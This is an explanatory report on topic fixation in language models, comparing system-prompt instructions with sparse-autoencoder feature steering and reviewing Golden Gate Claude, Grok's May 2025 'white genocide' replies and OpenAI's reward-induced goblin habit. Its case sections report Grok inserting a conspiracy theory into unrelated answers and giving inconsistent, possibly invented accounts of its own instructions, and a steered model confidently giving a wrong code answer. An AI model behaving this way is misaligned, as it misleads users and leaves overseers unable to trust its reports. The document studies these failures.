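# Topic fixation in language models under prompting and feature steering

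## What topic fixation is and the two ways of causing it

Topic fixation is a language model's tendency to bring up one subject in answers to unrelated questions. People can cause it in two ways, neither of which requires retraining the model. Prompting adds an instruction to the text the model receives before the user's question. Feature steering changes the numbers the model computes while it runs, so that an internal signal for the subject stays high whatever the user asks. Topic fixation can also happen by accident, as in May 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok began raising South African racial politics in unrelated replies after an edit to its prompt.

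In May 2024 Anthropic put online a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with the model's internal signal for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, when a user asked this model how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Someone could instead leave the model's internals alone and write "always mention the Golden Gate Bridge" above the conversation. Asked the same question, the model might then answer, in an invented example, "Ten dollars will buy a good used paperback. You could read it on a bench with a view of the Golden Gate Bridge." Both answers bring in the bridge, but the prompted model's suggestion would still be usable without it, while the steered model's suggestion depends on it. One pair of answers, one of them invented, can't establish that the two methods differ in general, but it shows what to compare.

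Leakage covers both answers. It means any influence of a prompted or steered concept on an answer where the concept is irrelevant, whether or not the answer names it. Mentioning the bridge to a user who asks for San Francisco landmarks is not leakage, because the bridge is relevant.

### How text becomes activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It predicts the next token, appends it to the text and repeats. Everything the model writes therefore becomes part of its input, so a subject mentioned in the first sentence can influence every later one.

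Between input and prediction lies a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds a long list of numbers for every token, and these numbers are its activations. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, write the update for token $i$ at layer $\ell$ in two steps:

$$\tilde h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}\big(h_{1:i}^{(\ell)}\big), \qquad h_i^{(\ell+1)} = \tilde h_i^{(\ell)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}\big(\tilde h_i^{(\ell)}\big)$$

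The plus signs mean that each layer computes something from the list $h_i$ and adds the result to it, so $h_i$ is a running sum of everything the layers have contributed so far. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes it as a shared communication channel, in which the output of any component can influence any component further along. A vector that a researcher adds at a middle layer reaches later layers in the same way as the model's own contributions.

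The two added terms do different jobs. The MLP, a small network inside each layer, works on one token's numbers at a time. Attention is the part that looks at other tokens. For the token in hand the model computes a query vector $q$, and for each token it can look at, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The output is an average of the values, weighted by how well each key matches the query:

$$o = \frac{\sum_j a_j v_j}{\sum_j a_j}, \qquad a_j = \exp\!\left(\frac{q^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

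where $d_k$ is the length of the key vectors. Attention only looks backward. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, illustrate this with the word "bar", which comes early in one sentence about closing time and early in another about metal. In both, the activations at "bar" can't yet tell the pub from the rod, because the words that settle it come later.

Every later token in a conversation can attend to an instruction placed at the top. Attention is also the only way the instruction's content reaches those tokens, as Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) point out in *Steer Like the LLM*. If a later token's queries match the instruction's keys poorly, little of the instruction reaches that token.

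Such an instruction usually goes in the system prompt, the text that a chatbot's operator places before the conversation to tell the model how to behave. Users normally don't see it, but Willison (2025) notes in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* that Anthropic publishes most of the system prompts for its chat models. Experiments that force a subject on a model use much the same method. Jørgensen and Hansen have a second model write an instruction, for instance that the model "must always incorporate the concept of baseball into your responses", and then append a task, such as writing a poem.

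### Features and sparse autoencoders

The internal route requires finding some part of the activations that represents the bridge and not much else. Single numbers in the list work poorly for this because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for features instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts the presence of a concept and causally matters to its expression. In most work on steering, and in the rest of this report, that structure is a direction, a fixed pattern of numbers that can be present in the activations to a greater or lesser degree.

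Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that steers a model toward or away from refusing requests may not be the only way the model represents refusal, or the whole of it. Similarly, finding one direction that steers a model toward the topic of bridges does not mean that the researcher has found everything the model uses to represent bridges.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding many such directions at once without naming the concepts in advance. It is a second, separate network, which researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features out of a very large set. With $x$ for the activations at one token, the rewritten version is

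$$\hat x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector (the bias), $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length one, and $f_i(x)$ is that feature's value at this token, which is zero or positive. Training penalizes the distance between $x$ and $\hat x$. It also penalizes large feature values, which pushes most of them to zero.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. The features had no labels, so the researchers inferred what each one represented from the text that activated it. One feature in the largest SAE reached its highest values almost exclusively on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and it was also active on Wikipedia's opening sentence about the bridge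 in several other languages. At lower values, it was active on references to other monuments and similar bridges.

In all three SAEs, the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% that the features do not capture. The formula for clamping uses the reconstruction error, $e = x - \hat x$.

### Adding a vector and clamping a feature

Activation steering means changing a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights or its prompt. The plain version adds the same vector at every token it touches:

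$$x' = x + \alpha d$$

The number $\alpha$ is the steering strength. The direction $d$ can come from any source. A common way to get it is to take the average activations on texts that contain the concept and subtract the average on texts that don't. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) includes this method in its benchmark of steering methods. When $d$ is the direction of an SAE feature, the method is called feature steering.

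Clamping is the variant that Templeton and colleagues used. They split the activations into the SAE's reconstruction and the error, set one feature $k$ to a chosen value $c$, leave every other feature and the error as they were, and let the later layers run on the result. Writing that out and canceling what stays the same gives

$$x' = x + \big(c - f_k(x)\big)\, d_k$$

So clamping is an addition too, but the amount depends on how active the feature already was. Some made-up numbers show the difference, with a strength of 6 for the addition and a target of 6 for the clamp:

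| Token | Feature's own value | After adding 6 | After clamping to 6 | What the clamp added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated word | 0 | 6 | 6 | +6 |
| A word about bridges in general | 4 | 10 | 6 | +2 |
| The name of the bridge | 9 | 15 | 6 | −3 |

Addition and clamping have the same effect on the unrelated word. When the text is already about the bridge, addition raises the feature's value further, while clamping holds it at the target, which in the last row means lowering it. Wu and colleagues also tried a one-sided clamp that raises the value only when it is below the target, which would give 6, 6 and 9. The difference between addition and clamping matters in long answers, because once a steered model has written about the bridge, the feature would be partly active even without steering, and addition would raise it further.

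At very high settings, clamping a feature and adding to it have nearly the same effect. Templeton and colleagues clamped the bridge feature to ten times the highest value they had seen in the SAE's training data, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. Adding the same amount would have put the feature between ten and eleven times that maximum, since its own value rarely exceeds the maximum. They typically had to go beyond the natural range to get interesting results, and they suspect this was because they changed one feature alone, whereas ordinary text would activate several related features together. Which method works better seems to depend on the model. On two versions of Google's Gemma 2, Wu and colleagues found that clamping worked worse than addition on average, though clamping did markedly better on the larger version than on the smaller one.

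Steering strengths can't be compared directly across papers. Templeton and colleagues express strength as a multiple of a feature's observed maximum. Jørgensen and Hansen clamp features to raw values between 100 and 575, and *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) adds every feature at a strength of 5. The first two groups steer at every token, including those in the user's question, whereas the third paper steers only the tokens the model generates.

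### What an instruction carries and a clamp does not

An instruction is text that the model processes together with the rest of the conversation. It can specify when it applies. For example, an instruction can be to mention the bridge when someone asks about travel but leave it out of computer code. The model may follow such a condition badly or not at all, but the condition is among the tokens, so attention can use it where it is relevant.

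The clamp's formula contains the activations, one direction and a constant, but no condition that limits when it applies. The clamp overwrites $f_k(x)$, the number in the reconstruction that best indicates whether the bridge has come up in the text. Later layers therefore receive the same strong bridge signal whether a question is about lunch money or suspension cables.

Heyman and Vandeputte measured how a prompt's influence varies from token to token. They took answers that a model had written under a steering prompt and ran the same text through the model with and without the prompt. They then subtracted one set of activations from the other to find the prompt's contribution at each token. In Llama-3.2-3B, with a prompt that asked for sycophancy (flattering agreement), the contribution was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. They saw similar patterns with other attributes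 and other models. Neither adding a constant vector nor holding a feature at one level throughout reproduces this variation.

The contrast between prompting and steering has limits. A clamp overwrites a single feature and leaves the other information about the question intact, so Golden Gate Claude's reply about the $10 still suggested a way to spend it. Activation arithmetic can also, in principle, copy anything a prompt does. Zhu and Zhu prove that, for a single attention head and under mild conditions, some shift to an existing token's activations exactly reproduces the output that an added prompt token would have caused. But that shift depends on both the prompt token and the attending token, and the match gets worse as the attending token changes. A fixed vector or clamp doesn't adjust to either token.

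### Three forms of leakage

The most visible form is naming the subject. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison asked that model for pet pelican names. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", which it justified by citing the bird's orange color and beautiful suspension cables. The model answered the question but brought the bridge into its answer. A word search easily finds this kind of leakage.

A subject can also influence an answer without being mentioned. In a hypothetical example, a model steered toward the bridge is asked about paint for a garden fence and recommends reddish orange because it shows up well in fog. Templeton and colleagues reported a real and more harmful case, involving a feature for addition in computer code. They clamped the feature to five times its maximum and asked the model for the output of a short function that multiplies 1 by 2. The unsteered model had answered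 2, but the steered model answered 3 and explained that the function returns the sum of its arguments. The steered answer addressed the question, so a reader who hadn't checked the code would have no reason to suspect an error.

The model can also lose the thread, meaning that its response no longer answers the question. It might write fluent paragraphs about the bridge and never get to the $10. In extreme cases, the language itself breaks down. When Templeton and colleagues clamped features to around a hundred times their maximum, they typically got nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely.

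Common measurements do not clearly distinguish these forms. Wu and colleagues have a language model grade each steered answer from 0 to 2 on how well it incorporates the concept, how well it relates to the instruction and how fluent it is. They combine the grades with a harmonic mean, which is zero if any grade is zero. A fluent, relevant answer that never mentions the bridge therefore scores the same as a fluent essay on the bridge that ignores the question, although these are opposite outcomes for anyone studying leakage. The separate grades distinguish the two, but could still miss the problem with the wrong sum, which is fluent and on topic. Comparing each answer with the same model's unsteered answer is more likely to detect color. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* does this with a judge model that rates, from 1 to 5, how the steered text differs from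 the unsteered text in its relation to the concept, with 3 for no difference.

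## Three public cases: a clamped feature, an edited system prompt and a training reward

Topic fixation has appeared in public chatbots at least three times, with a different cause each time. Anthropic produced it on purpose in May 2024 by turning up one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. Grok, which answers posts on the social network X, showed it for part of a day in May 2025 after someone edited its system prompt. Over several releases, OpenAI's models began mentioning goblins often, and in April 2026 the company traced this to a reward it had used in training. The three companies disclosed very different amounts of information, so the evidence linking cause to fixation is much stronger in some cases than in others.

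### Golden Gate Claude

Golden Gate Claude grew out of a test of whether a feature had been named correctly. Templeton and colleagues had named the feature after the Golden Gate Bridge because of the text that activated it, but the name might have been wrong. They wanted evidence that the bridge is reliably present in the text when the feature is active, and that changing the feature's value changes the model's output in a matching way. They tested the second claim by clamping the feature at ten times its maximum, which led the model to identify itself as the bridge. They had chosen the name by looking only at text where the feature was active, but they clamped the feature in a conversation where it would otherwise have been inactive. The model's behavior therefore matched the name in a setting that hadn't been used to choose it.

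The researchers also clamped a feature for transit infrastructure, which is active on text about trains, ferries, tunnels and bridges. When they set it to five times its maximum activation, the model mentioned a bridge in an answer that otherwise had none. So more than one feature can make the model mention a bridge, and a reader who saw only the answer couldn't tell which one the researchers had clamped.

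Critics of the bridge label note that the feature also activates weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. They read the paper's own scores as showing that the median text that activates the feature at any strength is irrelevant to the Golden Gate Bridge. If they are right, the label is accurate for the strongest activations but misleading for most of the range.

Those scores came from Claude 3 Opus, another Anthropic model. For each of several features, it rated about 1,000 activating texts on a scale from 0 (unrelated to the feature's description) to 3 (cleanly identified by the feature). Texts that produced strong activations matched the description well, and the match got worse as activations weakened. Templeton and colleagues offer several possible reasons. A feature's value might represent how confident the model is that a concept is present, or it might be high for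 central examples of the concept and low for related ideas. The SAE might also separate features imperfectly, or the description might be slightly off. They answer the objection by arguing that very weak activations probably don't mean much, and that the largest activations, which are the specific ones, have the most effect on the model's behavior.

For topic fixation, this answer seems good enough. A clamp at ten times the maximum is far from the range where the label fails, and the behavior it caused concerned the right bridge. The objection is stronger against using the feature as a detector, because a passage with a low reading could be about Alcatraz instead of the Golden Gate Bridge.

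In the same week as the paper, Anthropic put a steered model online for 24 hours. Anyone could talk to it by clicking a bridge logo on the company's chat site. Besides the advice to spend $10 on the bridge toll, Anthropic's announcement describes a love story about a car eager to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. When asked what it imagined it looked like, the model would probably answer the Golden Gate Bridge. Willison got a recipe for chocolate-covered pretzels that called for wiping away any fog before pouring the chocolate and ended with an assurance that "the bridge will remain accessible for pedestrians to walk along it."

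The harm from the fixation depended on the request. The love story about the car is still a love story, since a love story can be about anything. A recipe allows much less freedom. By the end of Willison's pretzel recipe, the cook was pouring chocolate over a bridge, and the instructions were not much use for making pretzels.

Anthropic described the intervention as "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activations. It said it had not asked the model to play a part, added a system prompt telling Claude to pretend to be a bridge, or fine-tuned the model by training it further on new examples. "Precise" and "surgical" fairly describe where Anthropic intervened, since it turned up a single feature out of millions, but not the effects, which extended to love stories and pretzels. By Anthropic's own account, replies to most queries started to mention the bridge even when it wasn't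 directly relevant.

The clamped feature has the clearest cause of the three cases, because the people who reported the fixation had also produced it and could compare the model with its unsteered version. The announcement provides little data, however. It doesn't give the demo's steering strength (the factor of ten comes from the paper's experiment), and it describes a few memorable answers without counting how many mentioned the bridge. Outsiders had a day to try the model and no access to its activations. A later reproduction, with the Eiffel Tower as its subject, used an open model whose activations outsiders could examine.

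### Grok on May 14, 2025

On May 14, 2025, many people who tagged Grok in posts on X got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. The phrase refers to a conspiracy theory about a plot to exterminate white people, in this case South Africa's white farmers. Nolan and Smith (2025), in *Elon Musk’s AI says it was ‘instructed by my creators at xAI’*, called the allegations unfounded and cited police data suggesting that farm attacks affect all racial groups and are usually motivated by theft. The subject was in the news that week because the United States had just admitted a first group of white South Africans as refugees.

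Many of the replies answered the question before turning to South Africa. When a user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok replied that the streaming service had done so twice since 2020, then began a new paragraph about South Africa with no transition. Another user asked Grok to explain a post by Pope Leo XIV in terms of the video game Fortnite. Grok did so for several sentences, with advice on dropping weapons and building a base with one's squad, then turned to farm attacks. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* reproduced a reply about the baseball player Gunnar Henderson that gave a statistic for his season and continued with "Regarding the South African context", although the question had nothing to do with South Africa.

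In other replies, Grok discussed the subject instead of answering the question. Kellogg (2025) collected one such reply in a thread on the social network Bluesky. A user had asked whether a list of the pitcher Max Scherzer's earnings was accurate, and Grok discussed South African farmers and never mentioned baseball. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" According to Newsday (2025), the reply began, "The claim of white genocide is highly controversial."

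Kellogg's thread also contains a rhyming riddle about buried treasure. Grok interpreted it as a reference to "Kill the Boer", an anti-apartheid song that comes up in most of these replies. Grok offered the South African material as the solution to the riddle, rather than adding it after an answer or changing the subject. Golden Gate Claude did the same with its own topic when it answered the question about the $10.

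The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) relays a CNBC report that users repeatedly told Grok its answers were off topic, but its replies would include an apology and then return to the subject of South Africa. An edited system prompt would explain this well, because the model processes that prompt again for every reply, and a user's complaint doesn't remove it.

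The replies also took a different position on the claim than Grok did before and after. On Tuesday, users had asked Grok about a video of white crosses along a South African road. A widely shared post said there was one cross for each murdered white farmer. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk’s xAI Says ‘Unauthorized Modification’ Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* reported that Grok had corrected the post, replying that the crosses stand for farmers of any race. On Wednesday, the reply about HBO expressed skepticism of "both narratives", and the reply about the Pope called the truth "murky." On Thursday, Grok told Nolan and Smith that the genocide claim was "widely debunked." The questions differed from day to day, so this is a loose comparison. But if whoever edited the prompt wanted Grok to endorse the claim, the edit had far less effect on Grok's conclusions than on its choice of topic.

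xAI explained itself late on Thursday, nearly two days after the change. According to its statement, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to posts on X, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated the company's policies. This confirms where the change was, when it took effect and roughly what kind of instruction it contained. xAI did not publish the wording or name the person responsible. Newsday attributed the change to an employee, but Gizmodo noted that xAI had avoided saying so directly.

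### Grok's account of its own instruction

Grok's own replies contain a much more detailed account. Its answers to questions from Nolan and Smith included the claim that its creators at xAI had explicitly directed it to accept the narrative of "white genocide" as real. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* gives further wording that Grok's output attributed to its system prompt, including an instruction to reflect this view in its responses "even if the query is unrelated." Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reported that Grok had also produced the text of the alleged change for the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci, but the article warned readers not to rely on that text.

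That warning is justified, because Grok gave other people different explanations. Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Can’t Stop Talking About ‘White Genocide’* (2025) printed a technical-sounding reply in which Grok attributed the behavior to a fine-tuning update in May that had given too much weight to a "topic cluster." Such an update would have changed the model's weights, which xAI did not mention in its statement. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that when CNBC asked Grok whether someone had specifically programmed it to promote the claim, it answered no. These explanations can't all be true, and a reader couldn't tell from their tone or detail which to believe.

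The quoted wording could still be genuine. A chatbot can copy text from its system prompt as long as the prompt is in its input. But it can also make up a plausible instruction, especially if the user has already suggested that there was one. After xAI restored the old prompt, Grok no longer had the edited text to copy from. Testing whether a model can explain its own fixation requires experiments in which the researcher knows the true cause.

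The exact wording of the edit determines whether the model itself made an error about where the instruction applied. If the edit really did include unrelated queries, Grok followed its instruction as written, and the incident is little evidence of whether the model can keep an instruction within its scope. If the edit covered only questions about South Africa, applying it to baseball salaries and dog photos was a striking failure to judge relevance. Golbeck assumed something like this second case when she guessed that someone had "hard-coded" the response and, by mistake, made it come up more often than intended. xAI's confirmed description, "a specific response on a political topic", fits either case, and the replies count as leakage in both.

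### Guessing the cause from the symptoms

Before xAI's statement, several observers tried to work out the cause from the replies. Kellogg was sure that it was feature boosting of the kind used for Golden Gate Claude, arguing that the behavior was "almost identical", that the method would take only a day or two to set up, and that there was "no other reasonable explanation." Mark Riedl, who directs Georgia Tech's School of Interactive Computing, gave 404 Media three possible causes: a system prompt that the model had followed unpredictably, fine-tuning that had gone wrong, or a deliberate change like the one in Golden Gate Claude.

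Matthew Guzdial, an AI researcher at the University of Alberta, told 404 Media that xAI was probably just adding text about South Africa in front of whatever users sent. If xAI's account is right, Guzdial was right and Kellogg was wrong. But one of Guzdial's reasons, that a more complex way of influencing the model's weights would have affected only relevant questions, doesn't hold in general. The goblin mentions in OpenAI's models came from a change to the weights, and they turned up in answers to questions that had nothing to do with goblins.

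Two other clues were better. Golbeck noticed that the replies kept making nearly the same points, whereas chatbot output normally varies. The transcripts repeatedly mention the song, the farm attacks and the courts. That suggests a fixed text containing those points, although fine-tuning on a few repetitive examples might produce the same result. Guzdial also pointed to the speed and carelessness of the rollout. The replies began and stopped within about a day, which makes a slow retraining unlikely but doesn't rule out a clamp, since an operator can switch one on and off just as quickly.

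So a careful observer could have judged the prompt the more likely cause but could not have ruled out steering. Kellogg's mistake was to assume that because the two sets of answers were alike, their causes were too. Golden Gate Claude was then the famous example of a chatbot that wouldn't drop a subject, so it naturally came to mind.

### xAI's remedies and their gaps

xAI promised three measures. It would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the public could review every change. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review, since whoever made this change had got around the existing process. And it would set up a team working around the clock to respond to bad answers that its automated systems missed. xAI does now have a public repository of prompts for both the Grok assistant and the bot on X.

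The review process started badly. According to NZCity, someone used the new repository to propose an instruction telling Grok to always regard claims of "white genocide" as true and to cite chants like "Kill the Boer". An xAI engineer accepted the proposal into the system prompt before the company reverted it. The repository was also incomplete. In July 2025, after Grok had posted antisemitic replies, xAI blamed a passage in the system prompt that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Willison pointed out that this passage appeared nowhere in the repository's history, and recommended that xAI update the repository automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt.

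Even a complete repository of prompts would not reveal a clamped feature or a retrained model, which can also cause fixation. An earlier edit, in February 2025, told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and xAI removed it. The Decoder reported that in tests that April Grok still did not repeat its earlier criticism of the two men, although xAI maintained that the prompt was unchanged. The Decoder suspected that xAI was using other controls, such as fine-tuning. The xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin answered "Good point" when someone called for more openness about such controls.

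The May edit may have affected Grok's replies on topics other than South Africa. On May 15, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, on the grounds that people can manipulate numbers for political narratives. According to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, xAI attributed this reply to the unauthorized change. The Decoder had suggested that the edit could have this effect if it contained a general instruction to doubt mainstream narratives. But the reply may instead have come from the prompts xAI published that Thursday, which Newsday found included instructions to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." The South Africa replies had apparently stopped by then, so the edited prompt may already have been gone. Without the text of the edit, nobody outside xAI can tell which instruction was responsible.

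### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's models developed an unintended habit of talking about goblins. The company's post-mortem, *Where the goblins came from* (April 29, 2026), traces the habit to GPT-5.1. After that model's release in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its output for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for both words to be included. The check showed that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

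A rise of 175% means 2.75 times the earlier rate. OpenAI did not publish the earlier rate, but the level did not look especially alarming at the time, so the word was presumably still rare. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI and its users noticed a bigger increase, and this time OpenAI looked at where the word "goblin" appeared.

They were mostly in one place. ChatGPT lets users choose a personality, which works partly through a system prompt, and one of the options was called Nerdy. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses and 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin." Those two shares imply a large difference between responses with and without the personality:

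$$\frac{66.7 / 2.5}{33.3 / 97.5} \approx 78$$

On average, Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. The ratio would be the same whether goblins appeared in one Nerdy response in ten or one in ten thousand.

The published part of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt contains nothing about goblins. In it, OpenAI tells the model to be an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" mentor who acknowledges the world's strangeness and undercuts pretension with playful language. These instructions might encourage a few whimsical metaphors, but they hardly explain why the same creature kept appearing, or why it appeared more often with each new model.

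OpenAI suspected the training that taught its models to follow personality instructions. This was reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers to a task, a reward signal scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The company used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

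This percentage is a share of datasets, so it doesn't measure the size of the advantage. It also doesn't show that the reward responded to the creature words themselves. Goblins may have been more common in playful answers, and OpenAI wanted to reward playfulness. The effect on the model would be much the same, because training on a high-scoring answer reinforces everything in it, including the parts that didn't raise the score.

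### How the habit outlived the persona

OpenAI gave the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. To find out whether the habit was spreading beyond that prompt, the company tracked creature words during training both with and without it. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. As a hypothetical example, if goblin mentions rose from 10 to 20 per thousand answers with the prompt, they would rise from about 1 to 2 per thousand without it. Most mentions would still appear under the persona, as they did in ChatGPT, even though the habit was also growing without it.

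The same weights produce the model's answers with and without the nerdy persona, so an update that makes goblins more likely in one setting can make them more likely in the other, even when the reward depends on the prompt. OpenAI concluded that reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a learned behavior stays within the condition that produced it.

Reusing the model's own writing could then make the problem worse. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that starts when training rewards a playful style and some of the rewarded answers happen to contain the word "goblin." The model then uses the word more often in the answers it writes during training. Some of those answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the text it is given, and the model uses the word even more often. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples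 containing "goblin" and "gremlin."

The search also turned up raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics. But most uses of "frog" were legitimate, so a word count alone would overstate the leakage.

GPT-5.4 Thinking used creature words less often after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, so the persona had been responsible for a good part of that use. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it used creature words more often than GPT-5.4 did, even excluding GPT-5.4's Nerdy answers, so the fixation that began with an optional persona was now present in the model without it.

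A training reward is a third route to topic fixation, alongside prompting and feature steering, and its effect is harder to undo. Anthropic could end Golden Gate Claude's fixation by removing the clamp, and Grok's apparently ended once xAI restored the old prompt. Retiring the Nerdy persona could not end GPT-5.5's fixation, because the habit was already in the model's weights.

OpenAI's evidence for this account is good but indirect. It consists of the concentration of goblin mentions under one persona, the audit of the reward, the parallel rise in mentions with and without the prompt, and the contents of the fine-tuning data. These fit together well, and OpenAI had access to training records, which outsiders lacked in the Grok case. But the company did not report comparing otherwise identical models trained with and without the Nerdy reward, which would have isolated the reward's effect.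 It appropriately writes only that the evidence "suggests" the habit spread from the Nerdy training.

### Repairing the model and suppressing the word

To fix the problem at its source, OpenAI removed the reward that favored creature words and filtered training data containing them. Both steps help only models that have not started training or are still early in it. GPT-5.5 had begun training before the company found the cause, and employees who tested it in Codex noticed the goblins immediately, so OpenAI also added an instruction to the model's prompt in Codex.

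Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* found the instruction in material that OpenAI had published on GitHub. The instruction, which appears twice in the prompt, forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons unless a creature is clearly relevant to the user's request. A programmer writing a fantasy game can therefore still get help with a goblin's hit points.

Clamping a goblin feature to zero would also suppress the concept in the fantasy game. The written exception avoids that, but it relies on the model to identify what is relevant, which a model with topic fixation does badly. OpenAI has not published how often GPT-5.5 follows the instruction or how often it wrongly avoids a creature that belongs in the answer.

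The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it. OpenAI's post-mortem includes a command for users who want to "let the creatures run free." It takes the stored instructions for GPT-5.5, deletes every line that contains the word "goblins", and starts Codex with what remains. The weights are the same either way, so anyone who runs GPT-5.5 under a prompt without the instruction should expect the original habit.

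### What case reports cannot settle

These cases show that topic fixation happens in chatbots that the public uses. A chatbot can answer correctly and then add a separate paragraph about the topic, discuss the topic instead of answering, give it as the solution to a riddle, or use it in a small metaphor that a user might find charming.

The three cases give very little evidence of how often topic fixation happens. People share replies that surprise them, and they would have had little reason to share a correct answer about HBO that stayed on topic. 404 Media wrote that Grok had gone off topic in answering "every question", while Platformer wrote that "many people" got such replies. Neither gave a count, and an outsider could hardly make one now, because Grok's replies from that day have largely disappeared from X. Anthropic wrote "most queries" without giving a number. Only OpenAI counted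 systematically, but it published increases and shares rather than the fraction of answers that mentioned a goblin.

The cases are also poorly suited to comparing causes. Grok often put its subject in a separate paragraph, while Golden Gate Claude tended to work the bridge into the answer itself. This difference could come from prompting versus steering, but the models and subjects also differed. A bridge fits easily into a story or a shopping suggestion, whereas a political controversy more naturally gets a paragraph that sets out what each side believes. The wording of xAI's edit is unknown and could also account for the difference, for example if it asked for a statement on the subject. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to prompt and steer the same model towards the same subject, then put the same questions to both versions and an unmodified one.

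## Theory: how an instruction and a steered feature each raise the odds of a subject

Whether prompting and steering should leak differently depends on how each changes the probability that a subject comes up. One theory holds that both add to the log-odds of a concept. A prompt's measured effect on the activations complicates this theory, because it is much less even across an answer than the effect of ordinary steering.

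### Prior odds and evidence

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A subject with a 20% chance of appearing in an answer has odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. The log-odds, written $L$ here, are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are zero at a probability of 50%, negative below it and positive above it. The probability can be recovered from the log-odds as $p = 1/(1+e^{-L})$.

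Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, apply log-odds to the control of language models. They assume that a model's answer depends on how probable some concept $c$ is, compared with an alternative $c'$ that covers everything else. They call this probability the model's belief in the concept and estimate it from the model's output. In their experiments $c$ is a persona, but for topic fixation it could be "this is an answer that brings up the bridge."

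Bayes' rule gives the probability of $c$ after the model has processed some text $T$ as $p(c)\,p(T \mid c)/p(T)$, and likewise for $c'$. Dividing one by the other cancels $p(T)$, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log\frac{p(c \mid T)}{p(c' \mid T)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(T \mid c)}{p(T \mid c')}$$

The left side is the log posterior odds, the log-odds after taking the text into account. The first term on the right is the log prior odds, the log-odds before any text. The second is the log likelihood ratio, which measures how much better $c$ predicts the text than $c'$ does. If both predict it equally well, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Bigelow and colleagues propose that a prompt changes the second term by supplying evidence, while steering changes the first.

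Their prompts consist of examples, not instructions. Each example is an earlier exchange in which the assistant answered as the persona would. Every answer fits $c$ and conflicts with $c'$, so the log likelihood ratio should grow in proportion to the number of examples, $N$. Earlier work had found that models gain less from each additional example, so their formula uses $\gamma N^k$ instead, where $\gamma$ sets the scale and $k$ is less than 1. If $k$ were 0.5, going from 16 examples to 64 would double the log likelihood ratio instead of quadrupling it.

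The steering term follows from an assumption about how models store concepts, the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that each concept has a direction $d$ in the activations, and that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to read off the concept's log-odds. With $h$ for the activations, $w$ for the weights and $w_0$ for a constant, the log-odds are $w^\top h + w_0$. Adding the steering vector $\alpha d$ to $h$ changes this to

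$$w^\top (h + \alpha d) + w_0 = \big(w^\top h + w_0\big) + \alpha\, w^\top d$$

The added term contains the steering strength and two fixed vectors, but nothing that depends on the text. Steering therefore raises the log-odds by the same amount for every input. A shift that is the same whatever the evidence is what a change in the prior would produce, which is why Bigelow and colleagues describe it as one. With $a = w^\top d$ and $b$ for the log prior odds, the whole model is

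$$L = b + a\alpha + \gamma N^k$$

### A worked example

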